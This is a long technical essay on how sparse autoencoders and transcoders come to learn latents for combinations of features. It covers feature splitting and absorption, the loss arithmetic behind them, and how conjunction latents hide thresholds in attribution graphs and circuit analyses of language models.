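# Dictionary latents that stand for combinations of features, and what they do to circuit explanations

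## Sparse dictionaries, circuit graphs and what counts as a conjunction

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Single neurons are difficult to use as the units of such an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore work instead with sparse dictionaries, which are long lists of learned units. Only a few of these units are active at any moment, and a person can name many of them.

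The names given to dictionary units are often more specific than expected. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred units for the word "the", each for a different kind of text. A unit for "the" in mathematical prose stands for both a word and a context. It is hard to tell from the unit alone whether this combination reflects the language model or the dictionary, and the answer affects any explanation built from such units.

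### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. Much interpretability research assumes that properties of the text, such as "this is French" or "this word starts with S", correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Under this assumption, a token's vector is a sum that includes some amount of the direction for each property present. A feature is a property that the model itself represents or computes with. A model can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present on any one token.

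A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that attempts to undo the overlap. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, and each entry of z is the activation of one learned unit, or latent. For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and adds a bias, and the function σ sets the result to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero in the common ReLU version, while a later version, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for every latent. The decoder gives each latent one direction, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. The encoder determines when and how strongly a latent fires, and the decoder determines the direction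 it adds to the reconstruction. A latent's encoder and decoder vectors are separate and can differ a good deal. In a replication that accompanies *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by λ, so a larger λ puts more weight on sparsity relative to accurate reconstruction. Some designs penalise or fix the number of active latents directly. The average number of active latents per token is the dictionary's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

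No term of this loss refers to the model's features. Researchers hope that a sparse description of the activations will happen to be a description in terms of features, and many papers call the learned units "features" too, as if this had worked. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "latents" because researchers still have to establish that the units match the model's features.

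### From dictionaries to circuit graphs

An SAE describes a state of the model, but explaining a computation also requires the steps between states. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately and nonlinearly. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that later layers read. The MLP step is hard to trace because one SAE latent's influence on another passes through the MLP's own neurons and changes with the input.

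The transcoder avoids this problem. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) keeps the SAE's two equations but trains the dictionary to predict the MLP's output from its input, x. The error term becomes the squared distance between MLP(x) and x̂, and the sparsity penalty is unchanged. After training, the transcoder can replace the MLP. Its latents have encoder vectors in the MLP's input space and decoder vectors in its output space, so they take over the layer's nonlinear computation, and their only nonlinearity is the firing threshold.

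*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained at Anthropic, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT predicts a layer's MLP output by summing what the latents at that layer and all earlier ones write to it. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs only one latent, whereas separate transcoders might need ten. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. When it replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

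An attribution graph is a diagram of what such a replacement does on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Each edge shows how much one node added to another. To make the edges exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt. Everything between two latents is then linear, and the input to any latent, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, they then prune the graph and often group latents with related meanings by hand.

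With the error nodes included, the replacement reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but not necessarily by the same steps. Its mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which its steps match the original's. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by perturbing the same direction in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. The local agreement is decent, but not close enough to rule out latents doing things that the model does not.

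### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The size and sparsity of a dictionary affect which latents it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same model and observed what they named feature splitting, where several more specific latents in a larger or sparser dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for a latent that fires on tokens starting with the letter L in a public dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model and found two, one for lower-case "l" and one for upper-case "L". Each of these latents already combines a letter and a case.

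Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and label, and the finer pair is more useful for some purposes. It causes more trouble in circuit work. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". They looked for a latent active on all twelve but found none, and the latents became less general as the CLT grew.

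Researchers disagree about what splitting reveals. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a large set of closely clustered true features, which a small dictionary summarizes and a larger one represents in more detail. But splitting also occurs when the data has no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data drawn from two clusters, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

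Feature absorption is less visible. In another of the Gemma dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fired there instead. The direction it writes includes a share of the "starts with S" direction, and their intervention tests on this token confirm that the model's spelling depends on that share. The specific latent, called the absorbing latent, has taken over the general latent's direction for this token, so the general latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues trace this to a hierarchy of features. Every "short" token starts with S, so the general feature is present whenever the specific one is, and one active latent can reconstruct both at a lower penalty than two.

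Someone who reads only the top examples of the "starts with S" latent will see nothing wrong with it. They would notice that it doesn't activate on "short" only if they already knew that it should.

### What "a latent for A and B" can mean

The absorbing latent for "short" is a combination in one respect and not in another. It writes two features, "short" and "starts with S", but its firing rule only has to detect the word "short". So the phrase "a latent for A and B" needs taking apart, and "the" in mathematical prose will serve as the example. Let t be 1 when the token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 when the text is mathematical. Suppose the model's activation vector has the form

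$$x = x_0 + t\,d_{the} + m\,d_{math} + t\,m\,d_{both}$$

where each d is a direction and x₀ is everything else.

A latent may be a combination because its decoder vector is a **summed direction**, d_the + d_math, so that firing once adds both. If d_both is zero, the combination is only a matter of how the dictionary describes the model's vector. The vector has no component that joins the word to the context, and two separate latents would have written exactly the same thing.

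The latent may also have a **joint firing rule**, which makes it a conjunction detector: it fires only when the word and the context occur together. It fires on "the" in a proof, but not on "the" in a news story or "integral" in a proof. An encoder can do this by adding the evidence for the word and the context and setting the threshold higher than either can reach alone. But the rule is a property of the dictionary, which can apply it even to a vector in which d_both is zero.

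Or the latent may capture an **interaction direction**, meaning that d_both is not zero and the model itself adds something when word and context coincide, beyond what each contributes separately. *PolySAE* (2026), which proposes a decoder with explicit terms for such cases, gives the example of "coffee" and "star": a text about Starbucks may need a direction that differs from both. One can isolate the interaction by comparing four situations:

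$$x(1,1) - x(1,0) - x(0,1) + x(0,0) = d_{both}$$

The first number in each bracket is t and the second is m. Everything additive cancels.

A real token-in-context latent may be all of these at once. It can fire only on the joint case and write d_the + d_math + d_both. Its top examples then look the same whether d_both is large or zero, because they all come from the joint case. The labels are also rough. The best-known such latent, the mathematical "the" latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, raises the probability of words like "denominator", but it also fires more weakly on "this" and "special" when a noun phrase is to follow. Its rule is perhaps closer to "a noun phrase is coming, in mathematics".

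The answer can also differ between points in the model. Word and context may be combined as a plain sum in an MLP's input but interact in its output. A transcoder latent that fires only for a given word in a given context would then approximate a real step of the computation, whereas an SAE latent with the same firing rule, trained on the MLP's input, would represent an interaction that the model has not yet computed.

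Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ways to represent coloured shapes. A compositional code has one unit per colour and one per shape, so a black circle activates two units. A local code has one unit for every colour-shape pair. The local code is wasteful, but a later unit can do more with it, which could be a reason for a model to add an interaction. Suppose the later unit should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. With a compositional code, its input is a colour weight plus a shape weight. The inputs for the two wanted shapes have the same sum as the inputs for the two unwanted ones, because each sum includes the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. No threshold can therefore separate the wanted shapes from the unwanted ones. With a local code, the later unit only needs positive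 weights from the units for the two wanted pairs.

Olah warns that being able to read a property off a model's activations doesn't show that the property is a separate feature in them. A linear classifier can read "red" off the local code by adding up the units for all the red pairs, even though the code has no unit for red.

Bricken and colleagues applied the same distinction to their hundred or so latents for "the". The model may use a compositional code that the sparsity penalty has pushed the dictionary to represent as a local one, or the model itself may use a local code. They thought the second was probably true to some extent, because a model with separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects on the next-word prediction, and it might benefit from sharper predictions than that sum allows.

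This is a reason to expect interactions, not a measurement of them, and it is weaker than it looks. The preferences are logits, scores that the model exponentiates to get probabilities, so adding to a word's logit multiplies its probability relative to other words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" makes "denominator" 5 times as likely relative to some neutral word, and that a mathematical context makes it 20 times as likely. With both present, a purely additive model already makes it 100 times as likely. The model needs an interaction only if the figure in real text is different, say 400. Even then, it could keep its two separate features and add a third direction for the difference, without adopting a local code throughout.

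Shi and colleagues point out that one can call a merged latent an error only after saying what the dictionary was supposed to recover. If the model itself merges two correlated features, a dictionary that separates them is inaccurate.

This matters for circuits because an attribution graph adds together the edges into each node. A node for "the" in mathematical prose might receive one edge from the token "the" and others from the mathematical words before it. If the node requires both, its threshold enforces that requirement, and the graph has no edge for the threshold. Shi and colleagues make a related point about transcoder attributions in general, which assume that the receiving latent is active and so don't establish that the sending latent made it fire. A circuit built from conjunction detectors will therefore show only additive edges, whatever the model does. Either the model's computation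 on that prompt is close to additive, or the conjunctions have moved inside the latents, where the graph doesn't display them. A researcher could also make the opposite error, by finding that a latent fires only when several inputs occur together and crediting the model with a conjunction that only the dictionary computes.

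## Why a sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations

Training can produce a latent for a pair of features even when the interaction direction d_both is zero and two separate latents would suffice, because the pair latent lowers the loss. How much it lowers the loss depends on how often the features occur together and on whether the dictionary has spare latents.

### What one latent saves over two

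Let A and B be features with orthogonal directions of length 1. Let a be 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and define b the same way for B. SAE training usually also holds every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty without making the activations any sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

When both features are present, two separate latents each fire at strength 1, which costs 2 in L1, the sum of the activations. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions only has to fire at √2, the length of that sum. Averaged over all inputs, a latent for the combination therefore saves

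$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.59\,P(\text{both})$$

in L1, and P(both) in L0, because one latent is active where there would have been two. If the two directions overlap, the L1 saving shrinks (to 0.27 P(both) at a cosine similarity of 0.5), but the L0 saving stays the same.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an early version of this argument. He noted that the saving depends on the encoders. If the latents for A and B also fire when the combination latent does, three latents are active and the dictionary has become less sparse. A comment under the post gives encoders that avoid this. With the third one scaled to suit a decoder vector of length 1, they behave as follows:

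| Features present | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | √2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | √2 |

Only one latent fires in each case, and the reconstruction is exact. An ordinary SAE can learn all three encoders. The first two latents now mean "A without B" and "B without A" instead of "A" and "B".

This arrangement works for features that are either on or off. If A and B are both present at half strength, all three formulas give zero and the reconstruction loses both features. Till assumed that the two features occur together in roughly fixed proportions. If the proportions varied, he expected a larger dictionary to use several latents for the same pair, one for each common proportion.

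The feature rates in a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, described below, illustrate how much a latent for a combination can reduce L1. A parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and a child feature in 5%, so the average L1 is 0.30 with a separate latent for each feature. If the child never occurs without the parent, the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. Using one latent for each of these two cases lowers L1 to 0.20 + 0.05·√2, or about 0.271. If the features are independent, they coincide in only 1.25% of inputs, and the child also occurs alone. This third case needs its own latent, and L1 falls only to about 0.293.

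### Where absorption puts the conjunction

The third encoder in the table is a real conjunction detector. Absorption doesn't require one, because the absorbing latent only has to detect the child, which it can do by firing at √2·b.

The parent's latent fires at ReLU(a − b), or "parent and not child", so the logical compound is in its encoder. In the example of "short", this is the latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". The sum of the two features is in the decoder of the child's latent. A researcher who looks for combinations by asking what each latent fires on could easily miss both.

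Absorption leaves a trace in the weights, where the parent latent's encoder vector has a negative component along the child's direction but its decoder vector does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, though they add that an encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

"The" in mathematical prose differs from such cases because neither the word nor the context implies the other. A latent for the pair therefore has to fire only when both are present, and it takes up an extra place in the dictionary.

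### Four features in fifty dimensions

To check the hierarchical case, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features they chose, with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature appeared in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each, with strength 1 whenever present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. In a second run, the second feature (the child) occurred only with the first (the parent), though still in 5% of samples. Absorption appeared, as the derivation predicts. One latent fired when the parent occurred without the child, and another fired when the child occurred, with a decoder direction that combined the directions of both features. The two unrelated features kept their own latents.

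The run with independent features doesn't test whether they stay separate when the dictionary has more latents than features. The SAE had only four latents for four features, so a latent for a combination would have left one feature without its own latent.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They consider a family of dictionaries in which a number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the parent's direction the child latent writes:

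| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | d_parent − δ·d_child | d_parent |
| Child | d_child | d_child + δ·d_parent |

When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the expected L1 cost is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent alone})$$

This falls steadily as δ rises from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer with δ, so full absorption appears to save all of P(both). With decoder vectors of length 1, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the cost becomes

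$$P(\text{both})\,\bigl(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\bigr) + P(\text{parent alone})$$

This also falls all the way to δ = 1, but the total saving is the 0.59 P(both) derived earlier.

For these two features, no dictionary, even outside this family, can do better than full absorption. By the triangle inequality, when latents have decoder vectors of length 1, their activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. Full absorption reaches this minimum for both kinds of input. The SAE in the toy experiment had therefore found the best solution available under its loss, rather than getting stuck in a poor one.

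Features in a language model probably vary in strength, which weakens the effect. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary around 1, the parent latent did not always turn off when both features were active. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. If the decoder vectors have length 1, these figures imply that the child latent contributes 0.78 in the parent feature's direction and the parent latent adds the remaining 0.22. At a parent strength of 0.75, nothing remained for the parent latent to add, and it was off. They call this partial absorption.

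Absorption also occurs when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another run, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. With both present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and the child latent at 1.05. By the same arithmetic, the child latent adds about a third of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, even when the parent is absent. This causes a reconstruction error on those inputs, but they are rare, so it adds little to the average loss. A small amount of absorption δ reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to δ, while the squared error on the exceptions is proportional to δ². Some absorption therefore lowers the total loss at any positive penalty, and the optimal amount grows as the penalty rises or the exceptions become rarer. With a large enough penalty, the parent latent stops firing when both features are present, despite the exceptions.

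Absorption relies on the encoder differing from the decoder. A tied SAE uses the same vector for both. To reconstruct the parent feature when it appears alone, the parent latent's vector has to be d_parent. The latent then activates equally strongly with or without the child, so it can't turn off when both are present. In toy models, tying the weights restores one latent per feature, but reconstruction gets worse when the feature directions overlap.

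Latents for combinations can form without an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k latents that fire most strongly. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in a version of this design, using a toy model with twelve features. Merging two features into one latent frees one of the k places, which another latent can fill to reduce the reconstruction error.

### The price in dictionary size

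Absorbing a child into its parent takes no extra latents, but merging features that combine freely requires more. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 separate latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Using one latent for each pair takes 100 latents, with one active at a time. This halves L0 and reduces L1 from 2 to 1.41, but the dictionary is five times as large. With a third attribute of ten values, separate latents would number 30 and combined latents 1,000.

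Combinations therefore compete for places with features that don't yet have a latent. Till illustrates this with three features and three latents, where two of the features often occur together and the third is rare. Leaving the rare feature out costs a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs, but avoids the penalty λ that its latent would have incurred. A latent for the frequent pair is thus the better use of the third place when, roughly,

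$$0.59\,\lambda\,P(\text{both}) > (1-\lambda)\,P(\text{rare})$$

This applies to the example of "the" in mathematics. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that λ is 0.1, "the" makes up 5% of tokens, 2% of the text is mathematical, and the two are independent. They then occur together on one token in 1,000. A latent for the pair lowers the loss more than a latent for any feature that occurs less often than about once in 15,000 tokens. So a dictionary can contain a latent for "the" in mathematical prose even if the model has no interaction direction for the pair and the two are uncorrelated in the data.

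Enlarging the dictionary doesn't necessarily help. Till pointed out that the extra latents may go to rare features but also to more combinations of common ones. A researcher would then have to pick out the individual features from among many similar combinations.

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on data modelled on Olah's coloured shapes. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs they trained on these activations mostly learned latents for colour-shape pairs. When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of the five runs shown found any of the original features. When the strengths were independent, nearly every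 setting of the learning rate and penalty produced latents for pairs.

Readers objected to the first of these results, and Anders agreed with them. If the two strengths are always equal, every activation lies on a diagonal between a colour axis and a shape axis. The diagonals are then the natural description of the data, and the data contain no information an SAE could use to identify the axes as the features the experimenters intended.

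The case with independent strengths is harder to dismiss. The L1 penalty is enough to explain why the latents lie along the diagonals. If both coordinates range evenly from −1 to 1, latents along the axes incur an average L1 penalty of 1, and latents along the diagonals incur about 0.94. Both sets have two latents active on a typical input, so the preference comes from penalising the size of activations, not the number of active latents. One reader attributed it to the data varying most along the diagonals, but points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction.

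Anders and colleagues also tried inputs that had only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs then recovered the original features more often, but not reliably, even when these inputs made up 75% of the data. Adding a penalty for similar decoder vectors didn't help. Some of these failures may come more from poor training than from a bad objective. Till noted in the comments that in the equal-strength case, few of the runs came close to the minimum of their training loss.

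### Counting bits instead of active latents

Neither L0 nor L1 gives a reason to stop at pairs. Both reach their minimum for exact reconstruction when the dictionary has a separate latent for every distinct activation vector, which amounts to a lookup table. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different measure of simplicity, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations. A message has to say which latents are active as well as how strongly, so its length per token is at most about

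$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. Splitting lowers L0 but raises D.

As an example, they use a public SAE for GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. With 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each strength, a token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. This seems to be a mistake, because 13,993 is the product of the 7 bits for the strength and the 1,999 bits for naming the entry, while the formula adds them, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

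A lookup table that covers only the activations in a real dataset is a harder case for the proposal. Naming one of a billion entries takes only 30 bits, so the message for each token would be far shorter than the SAE's. Most of the bits would be in the table itself, which stores 768 numbers per entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the count because its size doesn't depend on the amount of data, but a lookup table grows with the data. The argument against endless splitting holds only if the count includes the dictionary's bits.

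For pairs of features, the measure gives a clearer answer. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two latents for A and B with three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", and treat each latent as a separate on-off signal. The three-latent version always has the lower L0. When the two features are equally common, it has the shorter description only if they are strongly correlated. The same calculation for the parent (25%) and child (5%) gives:

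| Features | Dictionary | L0 | L1 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate latents | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.10 |
| Independent | Added combination latent | 0.288 | 0.293 | 1.12 |
| Child implies parent | Separate latents | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.10 |
| Child implies parent | Absorption | 0.250 | 0.271 | 1.01 |

For independent features, the combination latent is favoured by L0 and L1 but is no longer worth having when we count bits. For a hierarchy, absorption shortens the description as well as lowering L0 and L1. A code that mentions the child only when the parent is present does better than absorption, using 0.99 bits with separate latents. Partly for this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dictionaries arranged as trees, in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is.

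They also compared the description lengths of SAEs with the same reconstruction error on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments and points. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents were pen strokes shared by several digits.

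### When a sparse dictionary recovers the features

Many mathematical guarantees for sparse methods do not rule out a wrong dictionary, because they concern reading features back from a given representation, whereas an SAE also has to learn the features' directions. Shi and colleagues review results of this kind on how wide a layer must be for someone to read its features back. A single linear map that works for every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a sparse explanation of each activation vector separately, can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number.

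*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares such a search with SAEs and finds a systematic gap, which it attributes to SAEs using one fixed encoder for all inputs. Even an exact search would use combination latents, because once a dictionary contains the sum of two feature directions, the sparsest description of an input with both features uses that sum.

The level of sparsity has a more direct effect. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low or too high, and learns the correct ones only at the right value. In the toy hierarchy, the true features have an L0 of 0.30, so an SAE restricted to 0.25 can reconstruct every input only by absorbing one feature into the other. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most current SAEs have too low an L0, which would make combination latents more common than they need to be.

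*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that SAEs fail to recover concepts when their architecture ignores how those concepts are arranged in the activation space, and it rejects the idea that one SAE design can suit every concept. If that is right, two dictionaries trained on the same model can have latents for different combinations simply because their designs differ.

### Order carried by strength

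The derivation above treats a combination as a set of features that are present together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes a toy model whose latents combine this way, as an unordered bag. But some combinations depend on order, and a model can represent order without any feature for it.

*Order by Scale* describes a small transformer, with attention but no MLPs, that stores an ordered pair as a weighted sum of two vectors. The same two features are present in either order, and their relative weights show which item came first. With invented weights, "A then B" might be 0.7 of A's vector plus 0.3 of B's, and "B then A" might be 0.3 of A's plus 0.7 of B's.

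*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) applies SAEs to a toy model that represents order like this. In one SAE, the strength of a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this latent made the model swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Since scaling an inactive latent changes nothing, it must have been active for about 64% of outputs, so it was not sparse. It apparently encodes the order of many pairs at once, and recording only whether it is on or off loses that information.

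In another toy transformer, the pressure to merge features did not produce tidy combination latents. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) trains a two-layer model to retrieve facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". The first layer writes an address for each fact that combines the entity with the relation, and the second layer finds the matching address. A sum of an entity part and a relation part explains 99.8% of the variance in these addresses, so there is almost no interaction between the two. Linear probes still identify the joint address every time, and patching it changes the model's answer.

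SAEs trained on these activations preserved task accuracy but had no clean latents for the joint addresses. The paper counts this as something the SAEs missed, which is debatable, because separate latents for the entity and the relation would describe an additive address equally well. The absence of joint latents is also a little surprising. Each address pairs one entity with one relation, much as each coloured shape pairs a colour with a shape, and a latent for each pair would have lowered the L1 penalty if the dictionary had room for them all.

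## What an attribution graph shows when a latent is a conjunction

When a transcoder contains latents for combinations of features, those latents become nodes in attribution graphs. Each edge between one of them and another node has a single number, which is calculated without the target node's threshold.

### How an edge gets its weight

The simplest case is a pair of transcoder latents on the same token, with the source s in an earlier layer than the target t. The target's encoder takes a dot product with what the source has written, so Dunefsky and colleagues write the source's contribution to the target as

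$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where z_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. Only z_s depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the trained transcoders, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Two SAE latents on either side of an MLP have no such fixed weight.

Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of why a fixed weight is useful. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent on one prompt. A researcher would want to know whether a latent for English surnames could do the same, and whether the Polish-surname latent ever fires without the later one. The fixed weights largely show whether English surnames would contribute too, but they don't include the later latent's threshold, which determines whether Polish surnames are enough by themselves.

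In general, the source may be on an earlier token, with attention heads carrying its output forward. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues use for cross-layer transcoders covers this case:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{T} J_\ell\; e_t$$

We sum over layers because a cross-layer latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that maps a vector from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token and layer, with attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs held fixed. It adds up every path through attention heads and residual connections. Along each path, residual connections leave the vector unchanged, and each attention head multiplies it by the head's weight matrix and the head's attention weight on this prompt.

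The residual stream at the target is a sum of token embeddings, decoder vectors and error terms. With attention and normalisation fixed, each of these reaches the target through a fixed matrix, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Apart from any constant bias, the target's pre-activation is therefore exactly

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The target's activation also depends on a threshold. A JumpReLU latent outputs its pre-activation h_t if h_t exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues note that, strictly, only the pre-activation is linear in the activations of earlier latents. To derive their formula, Dunefsky and colleagues assume that the target is active, which lets them ignore the ReLU, and they leave out the encoder's bias. In a ReLU transcoder, the bias and the ReLU together set the threshold, so a latent with a bias of −1.5 fires only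 when its edges add up to more than 1.5.

Freezing attention hides another nonlinear step. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) expands an attention score into a sum over pairs of latents, where each term multiplies the activations of the two latents. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph has an edge from "Sally" to latents for saying "Sally", but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". So a graph can omit a conjunction even when no latent stands for one.

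### The same edges for an AND and for a sum

Let a target latent have two sources, a and b, each with activation 1 and a weight of 1 to the target. The pre-activation is 2 when both sources are present. Two possible thresholds give the following activations:

| Sources present | Pre-activation | Activation with threshold 1.5 | Activation with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
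| a only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the target is an AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves like a plain sum on these inputs. For a prompt where both sources are active, the attribution graph is the same for both thresholds, with two edges of 1 leading to a node with activation 2. But removing source a reduces the target's activation to 0 if it is an AND and to 1 if it is a sum.

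If the latent uses a ReLU instead of a JumpReLU, it outputs only the excess over the threshold. Biases of −1.5 and −0.5 then give joint activations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the interaction is 0.5 in both cases. That is all of the joint activation for the AND latent (bias −1.5) but only a third of it for the other. An interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the joint effect is reported with it.

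Ge and colleagues accept the nonlinearity in a transcoder but not the one in an MLP, because a transcoder's units are interpretable and the weights between them are constant. So when a main contributor to a latent fires on a new prompt, they largely expect the latent to fire again, unless new inputs with negative edges hold it back. This is true of the sum but not of the AND, which stays off when a occurs alone even though no edge is negative. Their formula for a node applies a ReLU to the weighted sum of its predecessors and omits the bias that their transcoders have. Without a bias or a threshold, two positive edges can't form an AND. They do acknowledge that only direct effects are linear and that indirect effects need not be, because of the ReLU inside each node.

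In blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents at random from a GPT-2 transcoder and tried to work out what they meant without reading the text that activated them. One latent received contributions from a semicolon at the current token and from a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, and the top examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. The circuit shows which inputs add to the latent's pre-activation, but not how many of them the latent needs in order to fire. The top examples would look the same if it also fired weakly on every other semicolon.

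Steering experiments can also fail to distinguish an AND from a sum. Ameisen and colleagues usually test a group of latents by setting them to the negative of their original activations. If a goes from 1 to −1, the pre-activation falls to 0, and both the AND and the sum turn off. In their study of how a model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", inhibiting the latents for "Digital" or those for "Analytics" weakened a group of latents for saying "DA". Both an AND and a sum would respond this way to such a strong intervention. Setting a to zero would distinguish them. Ameisen and colleagues use stronger interventions because smaller ones often fail to change the model's output, perhaps because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

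They also ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which sources matter, but weaker evidence about how the sources combine. In the AND example, each source supplies half of the target's input, but ablating either one removes all of the target's activity. A rank correlation is unaffected by such a difference if the order of the sources stays the same.

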